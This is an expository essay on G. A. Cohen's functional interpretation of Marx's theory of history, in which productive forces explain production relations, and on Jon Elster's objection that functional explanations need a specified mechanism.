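# Functional explanation in Marx's theory of history and the demand for a mechanism

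## What does it mean to say that productive forces explain production relations?

Historical materialism is Karl Marx's theory of history. On its best-known reading, the tools, skills and knowledge people use in production explain who controls labour and property in a society, and those relations of control in turn explain its law and politics. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave this reading its most substantial defence in 1978. He argued that a society has the economic relations it has because such relations would help its productive power grow. The social theorist Jon Elster objected that a benefit explains nothing until someone shows the process by which it brings about the thing explained, and much of the later debate is about whether he was right.

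Marx seldom discussed the theory at length, but in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859) he summarized in about a page what he called the guiding principle of his studies. People who produce together, he wrote, enter into relations that do not depend on their will, relations "appropriate to a given stage in the development" of their productive forces. Together these relations make up the economic structure of society, on which a legal and political superstructure rests. At some point the forces come into conflict with the relations that had so far furthered them. The relations then become fetters, and an era of social revolution begins. Marx added that no social order disappears before it has developed all the productive forces for which it has room. He listed the Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois modes of production as successive epochs.

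These sentences are hard to test because, as Sayer (1987) points out in *The Violence of Abstraction*, Marx mostly leaves the key terms of the Preface undefined there or defines them in terms of one another. The claim that the forces explain the relations has little content until we can tell the two apart.

Cohen (1978), in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (expanded in 2000), argues that "history is, fundamentally, the growth of human productive power" (quoted in Lock (1981), *G.A. Cohen and the crisis of Marxism*), and that forms of society rise and fall as they help or hinder this growth. Wolff (2011), in *Gerald Allan Cohen*, describes the book as an attempt to defend the beliefs of Cohen's Marxist family in Montreal by the standards of the analytical philosophy he had learned at Oxford. Cohen called his view old-fashioned, and most western Marxists had moved away from Marx's 1859 Preface.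 Levine and Wright (1980), in *Rationality and Class Struggle*, explain that they did so partly because Soviet leaders had pursued collectivisation and police terror for the sake of developing the productive forces.

Cohen belonged to a circle that came to be called analytical Marxism. From 1979 he met regularly with Elster, the economist John Roemer, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, the historian Robert Brenner and a few others, at first as the Non-Bullshit Marxism Group. Roemer (1986), in *Analytical Marxism*, explains that they wanted to pursue Marx's questions with the ordinary tools of logic, mathematics and economic modelling, and to keep whatever survived. They took Marx for a nineteenth-century social scientist who was bound to be wrong in places, and most of them cared more about whether an idea was coherent than about whether Marx had held it, though Cohen cared about both. They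 shared this method but not a doctrine. Brenner, for example, held that property relations must change before the productive forces can develop, which is almost the reverse of Cohen's view.

### The terms

Productive forces are what people use in producing. In an essay that Roemer reprints, Cohen divides them into means of production (tools, machinery, raw materials, premises) and labour power. Labour power covers the producers' strength and skill and the technical knowledge they apply, whether or not they understand it. Knowledge is the part most capable of growth, so in later history the development of the productive forces is largely the development of useful science.

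Among the borderline cases in his 1978 book, Cohen counts coffee that keeps a worker alert as a means of production, but not coffee that an employer serves to keep the staff content. Serving coffee for contentment, like hanging a pleasant mural on the factory wall, affects workers' willingness to work but not their capacity. Without some such distinction, a law or a sermon that made people work harder would be a productive force too, and the theory would end up explaining social arrangements by other social arrangements.

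Production relations are relations of economic power over labour power and means of production. Cohen describes them in terms of power rather than rights in response to the political theorist John Plamenatz, who had argued that economic relations cannot be described without legal language. On Plamenatz's view, a wage worker, for instance, is someone with the right to sell his labour. But legal rights belong to the superstructure, which the economic relations are meant to explain. Cohen's answer, as Wolff sets it out, was to describe the relations by what people are effectively able to do. A tenant whom nobody can in practice evict has power over the land, whatever the legal title. The law usually secures such powers, but it is separate from them.

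With relations understood in this way, Cohen can sort the main kinds of producer by how much power each has over two things:

| Producer | Power over his labour power | Power over the means of production he uses |
|---|---|---|
| Slave | None | None |
| Serf | Some | Some |
| Proletarian | All | None |
| Independent producer | All | All |

The proletarian is a wage worker who may offer his labour to any employer but controls no workplace. Cohen grants that the entries are idealised, since an actual slave might have had some say over his tools or hours. Each of the two columns allows three amounts, which makes nine combinations, and the 1978 book discusses the five that the table omits.

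The economic structure, which Marxists also call the base, consists only of a society's production relations. Most readers of Marx had also included the productive forces, apparently because they thought anything so important to the explanation must be part of the foundation, but Cohen leaves them out. Marx's own sentence names only the relations, and the forces are a different kind of thing. A loom is the same loom whether the weaver or a factory owner controls it, but the economic structure differs between the two cases. In Cohen's version of the metaphor, the forces are the ground on which the foundation stands. If they were part of the structure, the claim that they explain it would partly mean that they explain themselves.

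The superstructure consists of the legal and political institutions that rest on the economic structure. Cohen includes much less in it than many Marxists have. He does not count artistic creation as such, for example.

### How to measure productive power

If relations depend on the level of the forces, there must be a way to measure that level. Output per hour of labour works as long as the product stays the same: a village that gets the same wheat from half the labour has doubled its productive power in wheat. Over centuries, though, the products change, and a medieval harvest cannot be compared with the output of a car factory by counting. Cohen's solution is to hold one product fixed, namely the necessities that producers must consume to go on working. The less labour time a society needs to produce them, the higher its productive power.

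Suppose producers work a twelve-hour day and need ten of those hours to produce necessities. The remaining two hours are surplus, so it takes five producers to support one person who produces nothing. If better tools and methods then cut the time for necessities to four hours, each producer has a surplus of eight hours, enough to support two nonproducers. Productive power in necessities has increased 2.5-fold and the surplus fourfold.

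The measure doesn't depend on who gets the extra hours. The producers might rest, a landlord might take the hours as rent, or an investor might have the producers build machines. If the producers come to eat better and spend seven hours making what they consume, the level of the forces stays the same, because the measure counts only the time needed to make what they must have. It also counts what they could do with the available means and knowledge, whether or not they do it. If a rule about land or guild membership forces them to work inefficiently, so that the necessities actually take six hours, the level of the forces still stands at four. The theory needs this distinction because otherwise relations that hold back the use of the forces would seem to lower their level, and we could no longer see the mismatch between the forces and the relations.

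Cohen says that his main reason for choosing this measure is that it makes the match between forces and relations more plausible. A theorist is entitled to choose the measure on which his hypothesis is most likely to be true, but that choice is not evidence for the match. The evidence would have to come from history. Cohen also allows that the kind of forces a society has, not only their amount, helps to explain its relations.

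### Development, primacy and fettering

The theory rests on two theses. The first is the development thesis, that the productive forces tend to develop throughout history. Cohen bases it on the idea that somewhat rational people whose needs exceed their means will adopt better ways of producing when they find them. Because the thesis is about a tendency, he does not think a reversal such as the decline of the Roman Empire refutes it.

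The primacy thesis is that the level of development of the productive forces explains what kind of production relations a society has, and does so, in Cohen's words, "to a far greater extent than vice versa". Cohen's example, which Levine and Wright quote, is that slavery could not be the general condition of producers in a society of computer technology, because workers educated enough to run the machines would revolt and win. (The slave plantations of the American South look like an awkward case, since they supplied a modern industry, but Cohen follows Marx in treating them as a side growth of a textile market that free labour elsewhere had created.) Slavery equally rules out advanced technology, however, and this mutual constraint is not enough to give the forces primacy. The development thesis adds that the forces tend to grow and do not as a rule fall back. So although a decline of the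 forces could in principle bring them back into line with the relations, the relations change instead.

Cohen insists that production relations also affect the productive forces, by controlling how fast they grow. In his view, the forces explain the relations through this influence, because the relations obtain on account of how they would advance the forces. This is a functional explanation, which explains a thing by the benefit it would bring.

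Relations fetter the forces when they stop doing this and hold the forces back. The philosopher Richard Miller pressed Cohen on whether the forces must stop growing altogether or only grow more slowly than they would under other relations, and on what to say about a society that develops its forces quickly but uses them badly. Wolff reports that Cohen broadly accepted the complaint. In his later account, relations fetter the forces when the forces do less well than they would under some alternative. This is surely the better reading, since hardly any society has brought productive growth to a complete halt. But it makes fettering harder to observe, because one has to estimate how an economy would have done under relations it never had.

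Relations that have become fetters may still last for a while. Cohen's explanation is that they suited the productive forces until recently and that the class they empower has managed to keep control. He does not say in the essay how recently they must have suited the forces, so a defender of the theory could use this explanation to excuse almost any delay.

### Levels of surplus and types of society

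What, then, are the relations that go with each level? In the 1978 book (p. 198 of the English edition) Cohen matches four levels of surplus with four broad types of society:

| Level of productive development | Type of society |
|---|---|
| No surplus | Pre-class society |
| Some surplus, but less than the next level | Pre-capitalist class society |
| Moderately high surplus, but less than the next level | Capitalist society |
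| Massive surplus | Post-class society |

The first match holds almost by definition. A class that does not produce has to live on what others produce beyond their own needs, so it cannot exist without a surplus.

Once there is a small surplus, class society is possible. Cohen thinks class society is also necessary for the productive forces to grow further, because producers with so little to spare would not willingly give up their surplus for better tools. A class that takes the surplus from them can use some of it to improve tools, or at least let others do so.

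Capitalism becomes possible only later, because it depends on regular investment in new means of production, which a small surplus cannot support. The match also requires that capitalism be the only class society to develop the forces systematically, and Cohen's argument for this is about motives. He reasons that a lord or a slave owner wants the surplus for things he can enjoy, and a person can enjoy only so much. A capitalist firm pursues exchange value, which has no such limit, and competitors will ruin it if it does not produce efficiently. Cohen considers the objection that a ruler might want pyramids without end. He replies that this appetite would belong to the ruler and not to the economic system, and that a ruler who wants to use labour lavishly is unlikely to set resources aside for saving it.

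The last match concerns a future classless society. On this view, such a society needs a surplus so large that people no longer spend most of their time and energy on joyless work to meet pressing needs, and capitalism's role is to build up that surplus.

The table is coarse. Levine and Wright observe that it contains no criterion for telling one level from the next. The ten-hour society in the example above clearly belongs in the second row, but we cannot tell whether the four-hour society has a moderately high surplus or a massive one. The four levels also do not distinguish slavery from serfdom, which the table of producers kept apart. The Preface lists the ancient mode of production before the feudal, which seems to commit Marx to the view that serfdom needed more productive power than slavery and arose for that reason. Cohen finds this questionable, and notes that when Marx wrote about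 the origins of serfdom elsewhere, he mentioned military causes and did not claim that the productive forces had reached a higher level. Differences in the kind of productive forces might explain some of what the amount of surplus does not, since two farming societies with much the same surplus might need different kinds of irrigation and so come to have different relations. But Cohen claims only that the amount of surplus explains why neither a slave society nor a serf society was capitalist, not why one had slaves and the other had serfs.

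## Why did Cohen think the explanation had to be functional?

Even a perfect match between levels of surplus and types of society would not show which explains which. Marx thought that the forces explain the relations, but also that the relations strongly influence the forces. In his view, feudal relations at some point held production back, and capitalist relations then made it grow faster than ever. If the relations control the growth of the forces this much, it is hard to see why the forces should come first in the explanation.

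The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, in *From Contradiction to Catastrophe*, calls this difficulty the "primacy puzzle". It arises again between the economic structure and the superstructure, because Marx gave the economy priority over law and politics without denying that law and politics matter. Marx's writings support both sides of the puzzle. Tollefson, in *Marx's Thesis that the Forces of Production Determine the Relations of Production*, points out that Marx, in the introduction to the *Grundrisse*, his notebooks of the late 1850s, says production determines consumption, distribution and exchange but then grants that these influence production in turn. Tollefson adds that in the historical sketches of *The German Ideology*, the relations seem to affect the forces almost as much as the reverse.

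Cohen believed that Marx could hold both views at once if the explanation was functional. He had already sketched the idea in a 1970 paper, according to the British Academy's memoir of him, and built the 1978 book around it.

### The consistency argument

In the essay on forces and relations that Roemer reprints, Cohen ascribes four claims to Marx:

- How far a society's productive forces have developed explains what economic structure it has.
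- Its economic structure explains what superstructure it has.
- The economic structure promotes the development of the productive forces.
- The superstructure stabilises the economic structure.

The claims about promoting and stabilising show only that the economic structure is useful to the productive forces and that the superstructure is useful to the economic structure. They do not explain why either exists. The claims about explanation run in the opposite direction, from the forces to the economic structure to the superstructure. Cohen joins the two pairs of claims by making the useful effect part of the explanation. A society has its economic structure because a structure of that kind would promote the growth of its forces, and it has its superstructure because a superstructure of that kind would stabilise the economic structure. On this reading, the economic structure's influence on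 the forces is compatible with the primacy of the forces. The forces could not explain the economic structure in this way if it made no difference to their growth.

Cohen works the argument out for the law of property. If strangers try to take over a factory, the owner can call on the state to enforce the law. He therefore has effective power over the factory because he has a legal right to it, and the same is true of most economic powers in a law-abiding society. Cohen thinks a historical materialist should insist that rights explain powers in this way, even though this seems to refute Marx, since rights belong to the superstructure and powers to the base. But he also asks why the society has rights of this kind, and answers that the whole system of rights exists because it sustains a matching system of economic powers.

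The economy explains the legal system, but the legal system as a whole also holds up the economic structure as a whole. Cohen needs the functional answer to explain how both can be true. Explaining an owner's power by the owner's right is different from explaining the legal system by the economy, but this distinction does not remove the puzzle, because the puzzle also arises between the two systems as wholes.

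Cohen also finds hints of this kind of explanation in Marx's own practice. England's first Statute of Labourers dates from 1349, just after the plague. Marx called the plague the statute's pretext and not its cause, because laws of the same kind lasted for centuries after the pretext had gone. Cohen concludes that we have to explain the statute by the lasting effect of such laws on the developing society. Marx also remarked that Protestantism helped capital to emerge by turning traditional holidays into workdays, which Cohen reads as a partial explanation of why Protestantism arose. The statute is much stronger evidence, because the remark about holidays only mentions an effect, and Cohen himself warns that mentioning something's effect is not enough to explain it.

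### Three ways to say "because"

Cohen's two standard examples of functional explanation come from outside Marxism. Birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flight easier, and shoe factories operate on a large scale because large scale lowers costs. Each example explains something by one of its effects. This seems to explain the present by the future, and Cohen's reply depends on the exact form of the explanation. Let *e* be the growth of a shoe factory and *f* the fall in the cost of a pair of shoes.

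An explanation of the form "*e* occurred because *f* occurred" fails if *f* happened after *e*, because a later event cannot explain an earlier one. Costs fell only once the factory had grown, so the fall in costs cannot explain the growth.

The explanation also cannot be "*e* occurred because *e* caused *f*", that is, that the factory grew because its growth lowered costs. Cohen thinks this is closer to the truth, but it has the same fault. The growth lowered costs only after it had happened, so the fact that it lowered them cannot explain why it happened.

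Cohen therefore settles on a third form, in which *e* occurred because, as things already stood, something like *e* would bring about something like *f*. The factory grew because, in shoemaking at the time, a bigger factory would have lower costs. This was already true while every factory was still small, since it depended on the machines, the wages and the size of the market. It can therefore explain the growth without using a later event to explain an earlier one.

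The sociologist Percy Cohen had made the complaint about time in 1968, against sociologists who claimed that religion exists in order to sustain the moral foundations of society. He thought they were using a consequence to explain its cause. G. A. Cohen answers that the explanation cites society's need for a religion, which can exist before the religion does. G. A. Cohen reads Marx in the same way. At some level of skill and surplus, wage labour would make productive power grow faster than serfdom does, even if hardly anyone there works for wages, and this fact explains why wage labour spreads. Elster's objection begins with the question of how a fact about an arrangement that barely exists can bring that arrangement about.

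### Consequence laws

Cohen does not think that a single "because" of this kind can stand on its own. Behind it there has to be a general law, which he calls a consequence law. Rendueles (2006), in *Explicación funcional y sociología popular*, gives its rough form as (E→F)→E and illustrates it with the Hopi rain dance, a favourite example among sociologists. To explain the dance by the social cohesion it fosters is to rely on a law such as this one: where a rain dance would increase cohesion, people perform a rain dance. With the times put in, the general form is:

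> If an event of type E at time t₁ would bring about an event of type F at time t₂, then an event of type E occurs at time t₃.

F appears only inside the "if" clause, as something that would happen, so E can occur at t₃ before any F has occurred. In the simplest case t₁ and t₃ are the same moment, and a gap between them represents a delay. Cohen uses a single date when he applies the idea to history in the 1978 book. His claim, in a formula that Tollefson quotes, is that the relations are of kind R at time t because relations of kind R suit the use and development of the productive forces at t, given how developed the forces are at t.

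The "would" in the law is essential because the inner conditional of (E→F)→E has to state how things would go if E happened, just as calling a dry lump of sugar soluble states how it would behave in water. Logicians often treat "if E then F" as true whenever E does not happen. On that reading, if E did not happen, the inner conditional would be true, and by the law E would happen, which is a contradiction. So the law would just be equivalent to E, and F would make no difference.

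Rendueles objects to this. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, he argues that we can trust the statement about the dry lump because we have a theory of its structure, which it shares with the lumps that have dissolved. We have no such theory of social cohesion, and often only a vague idea of what it is. This seems to me a stronger objection to the functional explanation of the rain dance than to Marx's, since output per hour is at least measurable and we can sometimes compare neighbouring societies with different relations. But those comparisons are rough, and the neighbours usually differ in other ways too.

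For Cohen, evidence for a consequence law in the shoe industry would show that scale grows when, and only when, growth would bring savings. The "only when" matters because if factories also grew in trades where size brought no savings, the savings would probably not be the reason shoe factories grew.

### Being useful and existing because it is useful

That A is functional for B, meaning that A does B some good, does not show that B functionally explains A. Cohen illustrates this with ten communities that are about to fall apart because they have no religion. A prophet visits all ten. One community takes up his teaching and survives, and the other nine perish. The survivors needed a religion, but they adopted this one because they liked the prophet's looks, so their need does not explain their conversion.

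*Discussion Issues on Functional Explanations*, a set of teaching notes by the philosopher Daniel Hausman, gives an even plainer case. The earth is about 93 million miles from the sun, and mammals could not live here otherwise. Nobody thinks the needs of mammals explain the distance. Planets do not generally take up the positions mammals would require, so there is no consequence law to support such an explanation.

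Cohen accuses many Marxists of missing the distinction. They say that the capitalist state functions to protect capitalism. Laws that favour employers fit this claim, but welfare payments and legal immunities for trade unions do not obviously fit it, though an ingenious writer can always find an indirect way in which they help capitalism. The writer then assumes that this benefit explains the policy, often without noticing that this is a further step. So Cohen asks for two separate arguments, one that the state benefits capitalism and another that this benefit explains what the state does.

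Other Marxists rejected functional explanation, partly, Cohen argues, because they confused it with functionalism, a school of anthropology. Its leading figures, Bronisław Malinowski and A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, held that every element of a society supports the others and the whole. If that were true, there would be little room for class conflict and little reason to change anything. But one can explain some institutions by their function without believing that every institution has one. And in Cohen's version of Marx, institutions serve the growth of productive power, and that growth eventually requires people to overthrow the society they live in.

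### From functional explanation to primacy

Does the functional reading give the productive forces the primacy that Marx claimed for them? Cohen's derivation is short:

1. The level of productive power determines which relations would advance productive power.
2. Relations that advance productive power obtain because they advance it.
3. Therefore the level of productive power explains the nature of the economic structure.

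Premise 2 contains the functional explanation, but it does not establish primacy by itself. Suppose that two societies have the same tools and skills, but people in one of them think it shameful to work for wages. Wage labour might then raise output only in the other. Each society could have the relations that advance its productive forces, and have them because they do so, yet the belief would explain why the two societies' relations differ. Cohen notes that if the dominant ideology determined which relations would advance productive power, the conclusion would be false. Primacy therefore depends on premise 1, which he discusses much less in the essay.

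Tollefson raises two doubts that bear on the derivation. Other relations, which never existed, might have suited the forces equally well, in which case suitability cannot explain why a society got the relations it did. He also doubts whether technical expertise, which Cohen counts among the forces, is independent of ownership. If a change of ownership changes what people know how to do, the level of the forces partly depends on the relations it is supposed to explain.

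Periods of transition cause a different problem. When feudal relations have become fetters, capitalist relations would advance the forces, so by the consequence law they should exist, but they do not exist yet. Cohen explains obsolete relations by saying that they recently suited the forces and that the ruling class has managed to keep control. This explanation amounts to an exception to the law, and only its first half is functional, because past usefulness explains how the relations arose, while the interest of the ruling class explains why they persist. One could instead build the delay into the law by letting t₃ fall well after t₁, but the gap would need a limit, as Cohen's "recently" does.

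The functional claim about relations also depends on the functional claim about law. In *The Theory of the State in Cohen's Functional Interpretation of Marx's Theory of History*, Wetherly (2006) argues that the superstructure stabilises precisely those features of the relations that the forces need in order to develop. The level of the forces therefore cannot by itself explain why a type of economic structure lasts, because the structure also needs a suitable superstructure. The claim about law does not depend on the claim about relations, since law might exist for the sake of the economy whatever explains the economy's form. Wetherly also thinks that Cohen describes the base too narrowly, as a framework of power, and so gives too restrictive an account of why it needs a superstructure.

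In a country where wage labour would raise productivity but the courts will not protect private factories, capitalist relations will be insecure, however well they suit the productive forces. If the courts later start protecting the factories, a defender of Cohen has to explain why. The productive forces keep their primacy if the courts changed because the economy needed them to, but lose part of it if the courts changed because a foreign conqueror imposed his own legal code.

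### The 1982 revision

In the 1978 book, Cohen treated functional explanation as a kind of consequence explanation, which explains a thing by its propensity to have a certain kind of effect. He held that Darwin's theory of natural selection supports functional explanations of the organs of plants and animals, and inferred that it supports consequence explanations of them. He revised his position in "Functional Explanation, Consequence Explanation, and Marxism" (1982), where he contrasted functional explanation with consequence explanation.

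Today's birds have hollow bones because such bones helped their ancestors to fly, survive and breed. This explains the bones by their function, but it relies on what they have done, not simply on what they would do. A feature does not arise just because it would help a species, and many animals never acquired features that would benefit them. So natural selection can support the functional explanation of birds' bones without supporting a strict consequence law about organs.

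This matters for Marx's theory because a new set of production relations has no earlier instances that have already proved useful. If the theory is meant to explain why capitalism first arose, it has to appeal to the effects capitalist relations would have. If it only has to explain why those relations lasted and spread once they had arisen, perhaps by accident, the effects they had already had might be enough. Cohen still kept his reading of Marx. Left Voice, a socialist news site, quotes him from the 1982 paper as still holding that the function of the economic structure is to develop the productive forces, and that of the superstructure is to stabilise the economic structure.

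### Is there no other consistent reading?

Cohen writes in one place that only a functional treatment keeps Marx's theory consistent, and in another, more cautiously, that he knows of no other that does. He finds the "structural causality" of the French philosopher Louis Althusser opaque, and objects that Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, did not explain what he meant by calling the economy decisive "in the last resort". He rejects the argument of some Marxists that the base has priority because it limits what the superstructure can be, since the superstructure also limits the base. Others treat the priority of the economy as a useful rule of thumb for research, which he thinks in effect gives it up. Sayers (1984), in *Marxism and the Dialectical Method*, criticises Cohen, stressing that Marx himself based his account of society on the dialectical method.

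These leave out the most obvious alternative, which is ordinary causation in both directions over time. The forces at one date affect the relations a little later, and those relations then affect how the forces grow. Foxes and rabbits affect each other's numbers in the same way, without contradiction. Cohen could reply that this puts the forces and the relations on an equal footing, whereas Marx gave priority to the forces, and that is a good reply to an account modelled on foxes and rabbits.

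It does not work against every version, however. Let F be the level of the productive forces and R the kind of relations, and suppose that

R = g(F) and dF/dt = h(R), with h(R) always positive.

Suppose that at each moment the level of the productive forces fixes the relations of production, and the relations fix only how fast the forces grow. Households own their tools as long as the tools are small, and wage labour in factories takes over once the machines are too big for a cottage. The forces grow by 0.1 per cent a year under household production and by 1 per cent a year in factories. The forces then explain the relations, the relations strongly influence the forces, and the two statements are consistent. But the explanation is not functional, because factories replaced cottages on account of the size of the machines and would have done so even if they had slowed growth. So Cohen's consistency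 argument does not prove that the explanation has to be functional.

Marx's remarks on fettering give Cohen a better argument. Marx held that relations of production last while they further the productive forces and give way when they hold those forces back. In the model, it would be a coincidence if the relations that came in at each level suited further growth, and nothing makes old relations give way because they have become a hindrance. A functional explanation covers both points, which is a good reason to read Marx as Cohen does.

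Historians could also test Cohen's explanation by looking for a region where the new machines were already too big for cottages, but where household producers could have raised output as fast as factories would, perhaps by sharing a mill. If the size of the machines explains why relations change, factories should have replaced household production there anyway, whereas if Cohen is right, there is no reason to expect that they did.

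## What does the mechanism objection say?

Suppose historians found the pattern Cohen expects, and relations of production changed wherever new ones would have made output grow faster, and nowhere else. Elster would still ask how this came about. Even if wage labour would make a region more productive, people have to build the factories and release the serfs, and they act for reasons of their own. Elster wants an account of how the benefit led to their actions before he accepts that it explains them.

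Elster put the objection most bluntly in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), subtitled "The case for methodological individualism". Williams (2004), in the seminar notes *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9*, quotes Elster's verdict that without knowledge of the mechanisms at work among individuals, the grand Marxist claims are "condemned to remain at the level of speculation". Elster developed the case in two books, *Explaining Technical Change* (1983) and *Making Sense of Marx* (1985), then softened it a little in a 1986 essay, *Further thoughts on Marxism, functionalism and game theory*. There he still calls the demand for a mechanism the only workable rule for research, but he concedes that it is too strict in principle.

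### Intended and actual consequences

If a manufacturer builds a bigger shoe factory because she expects it to cut her costs, her expectation comes before the factory and helps to cause it. Elster calls this an intentional explanation. It rests on what she believed and wanted, so it holds even if her costs went up. A functional explanation cites the actual consequences, whether or not anyone foresaw them. If factories also grew in trades where managers wrongly expected savings, the managers' beliefs would explain the growth better than actual savings would.

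In his essay on functional explanation, Cohen says that shoe factories may have grown because wise managers sought the savings or because something like natural selection favoured large firms, and he thinks the functional explanation can be correct in either case. For Elster, an explanation based on the managers' foresight would replace the functional one. Their disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a functional explanation, and this matters for Marx. If a rising class brought in capitalist relations because it saw that they would raise output, Cohen could say that history had confirmed his view, while Elster could say that the explanation was never functional.

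Erik Olin Wright gives a more recent example in his comments on notes by Williams and other students. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who defended functional explanation, would call it a functional explanation to say that George W. Bush was re-elected because of his policies' effects on different voters. Elster would call the same explanation intentional, because voters acted on the effects they expected.

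Elster also answers the worry that a consequence comes too late to explain its cause. Cohen answers it by citing a fact about what an arrangement would do. Elster instead says that a functional explanation must be about a pattern of behaviour rather than a single event. What people did last year has effects that keep them, or others, doing similar things this year. On this view a functional explanation can show why a practice continues but not why it first appeared, so the rise of capitalism needs a different kind of explanation.

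### Five conditions

In *Explaining Technical Change* Elster sets out what it takes for a function to explain an institution or a pattern of behaviour. Let X be the pattern, Y its function and Z the group that benefits. Then Y explains X only if:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y is beneficial for Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise Y, or at least do not recognise that X causes it.
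5. Y maintains X by a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

An invented case illustrates the conditions. The people of a village soak their cassava root for several days before they eat it, because their parents did. Soaking removes a poison (condition 1), which keeps the villagers healthy (2). Nobody soaks the root to remove the poison (3), and nobody knows that soaking keeps them well (4). Families that soak the root raise more healthy children than families that don't, and the children learn the custom from their parents, so the custom lasts (5).

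If the villagers instead know about the poison, the third and fourth conditions fail and the explanation becomes intentional. If they don't know, but soak the root only because it is easier to peel afterwards and would go on doing so whether or not it made anyone healthier, the first four conditions still hold, since the custom benefits them without their knowing it. The fifth fails because their health has nothing to do with why they soak the root. For Elster, the fifth condition distinguishes a benefit that explains the custom from an accidental side effect.

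The 1982 article makes the same point with three theses. The first, the "weak functional paradigm", is that institutions often benefit some dominant structure in ways that nobody intends and that the beneficiaries do not trace to their source (quoted in the blog post *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster*, 2012). Hardly anyone would deny this. The "main functional paradigm" adds that such benefits explain the institutions, and the "strong" one that every institution has such a function. Elster complains that writers collect evidence for the first thesis and then assert the second.

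In Cohen's own theory, X is a set of production relations and Y is faster growth of the productive forces, but it is hard to say who Z is. Elster notes that Marx's explanations vary on this point. Marx explains what the state does by its benefit to the ruling class. He explains the relations of production by their benefit to technical progress, which serves society in general, though one might have expected him to cite the surplus that the ruling class extracts. Technical progress and the surplus can conflict. A lord may take more from his serfs than he could earn as an employer, even though output would grow faster under wage labour. If Z is the lord, the feedback supports serfdom. If Z is society as a whole, we need to know how a gain spread over everyone, much of it over people not yet born, acts on the few who can change the relations.

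### Why biology is different

When biologists find that a feature clearly helps an animal, as hollow bones help birds, natural selection allows them to infer that this is why the animal has it, without reconstructing the lives of its ancestors. Elster holds that social scientists cannot make the same inference. He argues in the 1982 article that functional analysis has "no place in the social sciences", because nothing in society corresponds to natural selection. That is too strong by his own standards, since he also accepts, in the same article, explanations that appeal to competition among firms. He can still consistently deny that social scientists may assume a process like natural selection wherever they find a benefit.

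Elster's reason, in his 1986 essay, is that institutions seldom catch up with their surroundings. Animals also adapt to changing surroundings, but those of institutions usually change too fast. He compares adaptation to an arrow following a moving target. Because no one is aiming it, the arrow can only fly towards where the target is now, not where it will be. If guild rules need a century to adjust to a technique that lasts thirty years, then at most dates we should expect to find rules that don't suit the technique in use.

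The argument is strongest for industrial societies. In Cohen's theory, relations of production adjust to the level of productive power, which changed slowly for most of history, so they would have had centuries to adjust. Elster gives no figures for the speed of either the change or the adjustment. His argument shows that we cannot assume institutions fit their surroundings, but not that they never do.

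The 2012 blog post objects that society does have an analogue of natural selection. Richard Dawkins and Daniel Dennett describe ideas and habits, which they call memes, as spreading by imitation much as genes spread by inheritance. But people copy many ideas and habits that do their society no good. So even if the theory of memes were correct, the fact that a habit benefits capitalism would not show that it exists for that reason.

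### Trade unions and the needs of the future

Elster first objects to Marx's own practice. In 1866 Marx wrote that trade unions grew out of workers' attempts to stop competing with one another and win better terms, and that their immediate concern was wages and hours. But "unconsciously to themselves", he wrote, they were becoming centres of organisation for the working class, and in that role they were even more important, as a means of abolishing wage labour.

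Elster grants that Marx may only have been listing what a revolution would require. But he suspects that Marx, who thought communism inevitable, treated anything it required as already explained, or at least felt no need to look for another explanation. If we read the passage as an explanation, it easily meets the first four conditions but has no feedback loop. A revolution that has not happened cannot make a worker pay his union dues. The worker also has a reason not to pay, because he will get the higher wage whether or not he joins. The passage therefore doesn't explain why workers joined.

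The passage is weaker evidence of functional thinking than Elster suggests. It opens with an ordinary explanation, that workers wanted better terms, and mentions the revolutionary role only as a further effect. Elster is right that Marx does not ask why any individual worker would take on the burden.

Elster has a clearer example in Marx's conduct during the German revolution of 1848. As editor of the newspaper *Neue Rheinische Zeitung*, Marx urged the German bourgeoisie to overthrow feudal rule. He expected the workers to help them to power and then turn against them. The bourgeoisie refused, and Elster comments that they could see this danger as well as Marx could. Marx had expected a class to do something on the grounds that history required it.

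### Who starts a quarrel and who gains from it

In a letter of April 1870, Marx wrote that the ordinary English worker hated the Irish worker as a competitor who lowered his standard of life. The English worker saw himself as a member of the ruling nation, and so became a tool of the people who ruled him. Marx thought that the press, the pulpit and the comic papers kept this hostility alive, and that it was the hidden cause of the English working class's weakness.

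The division suited employers. To ask whether this benefit explains the division, Elster borrows a distinction from the sociologist Georg Simmel. In *divide et impera*, or divide and rule, the party that gains from a quarrel has also caused it, like a police force that deliberately sets two gangs at war. In *tertius gaudens*, "the third who rejoices", a bystander gains from a quarrel it did nothing to start, as the police might if the gangs fell out by themselves. The third party gains in both cases, so we cannot tell from its gain whether it caused the quarrel.

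Elster thinks the first half of Marx's letter describes the second kind. Workers who resent being dominated can ease their frustration by drawing the main dividing line in society below themselves instead of above. On this account, the prejudice exists because it gives English workers this relief, and employers merely benefit from it. The end of the letter, where Marx says the ruling classes keep the hostility alive, describes divide and rule. Elster prefers the psychological account: "Ruling classes can exploit prejudices, but not create them." He thinks Marx could not believe that a division so convenient for the ruling classes was an accident.

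Elster's account is more convincing about how the prejudice began than about why it lasted, and "kept alive" is a claim about why it lasted. If newspaper owners printed anti-Irish cartoons in order to divide the workers, the explanation is intentional, and a historian should look for evidence of the plan in letters or instructions to editors. If they printed the cartoons because cartoons sold papers, they profited from the readers' own prejudice, and the employers' gain from a divided workforce again does not explain them. Elster's essay has no evidence about the editors' motives, so it does not settle which happened. But someone who says only that the division served the ruling class has not said which explanation they mean, and may be suggesting a conspiracy without accepting the burden of proving it.

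### Labour-saving inventions

When wages rise, inventions tend to save labour. Some Marxists have explained this by the needs of capital, because such inventions reduce the demand for workers and so hold wages down. Elster replies that capital is not a person "with eyes that see and hands that move". There are many separate capitalists, and no one has suggested that they decide together what kind of machine engineers should invent. One firm's new machine also has almost no effect on the general level of wages.

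The economist W. E. G. Salter showed in 1960 that higher wages give a firm no reason to prefer inventions that save labour. Economists who were not Marxists had usually assumed that they did. When wages go up, a firm will first use more machinery of the kinds it already knows. Suppose that after it has done so, a batch of shirts costs £50 in wages and £50 in machinery. An invention that cuts £5 from the wages is then worth exactly as much as one that cuts £5 from the cost of machinery, so the firm has as much reason to look for one as for the other.

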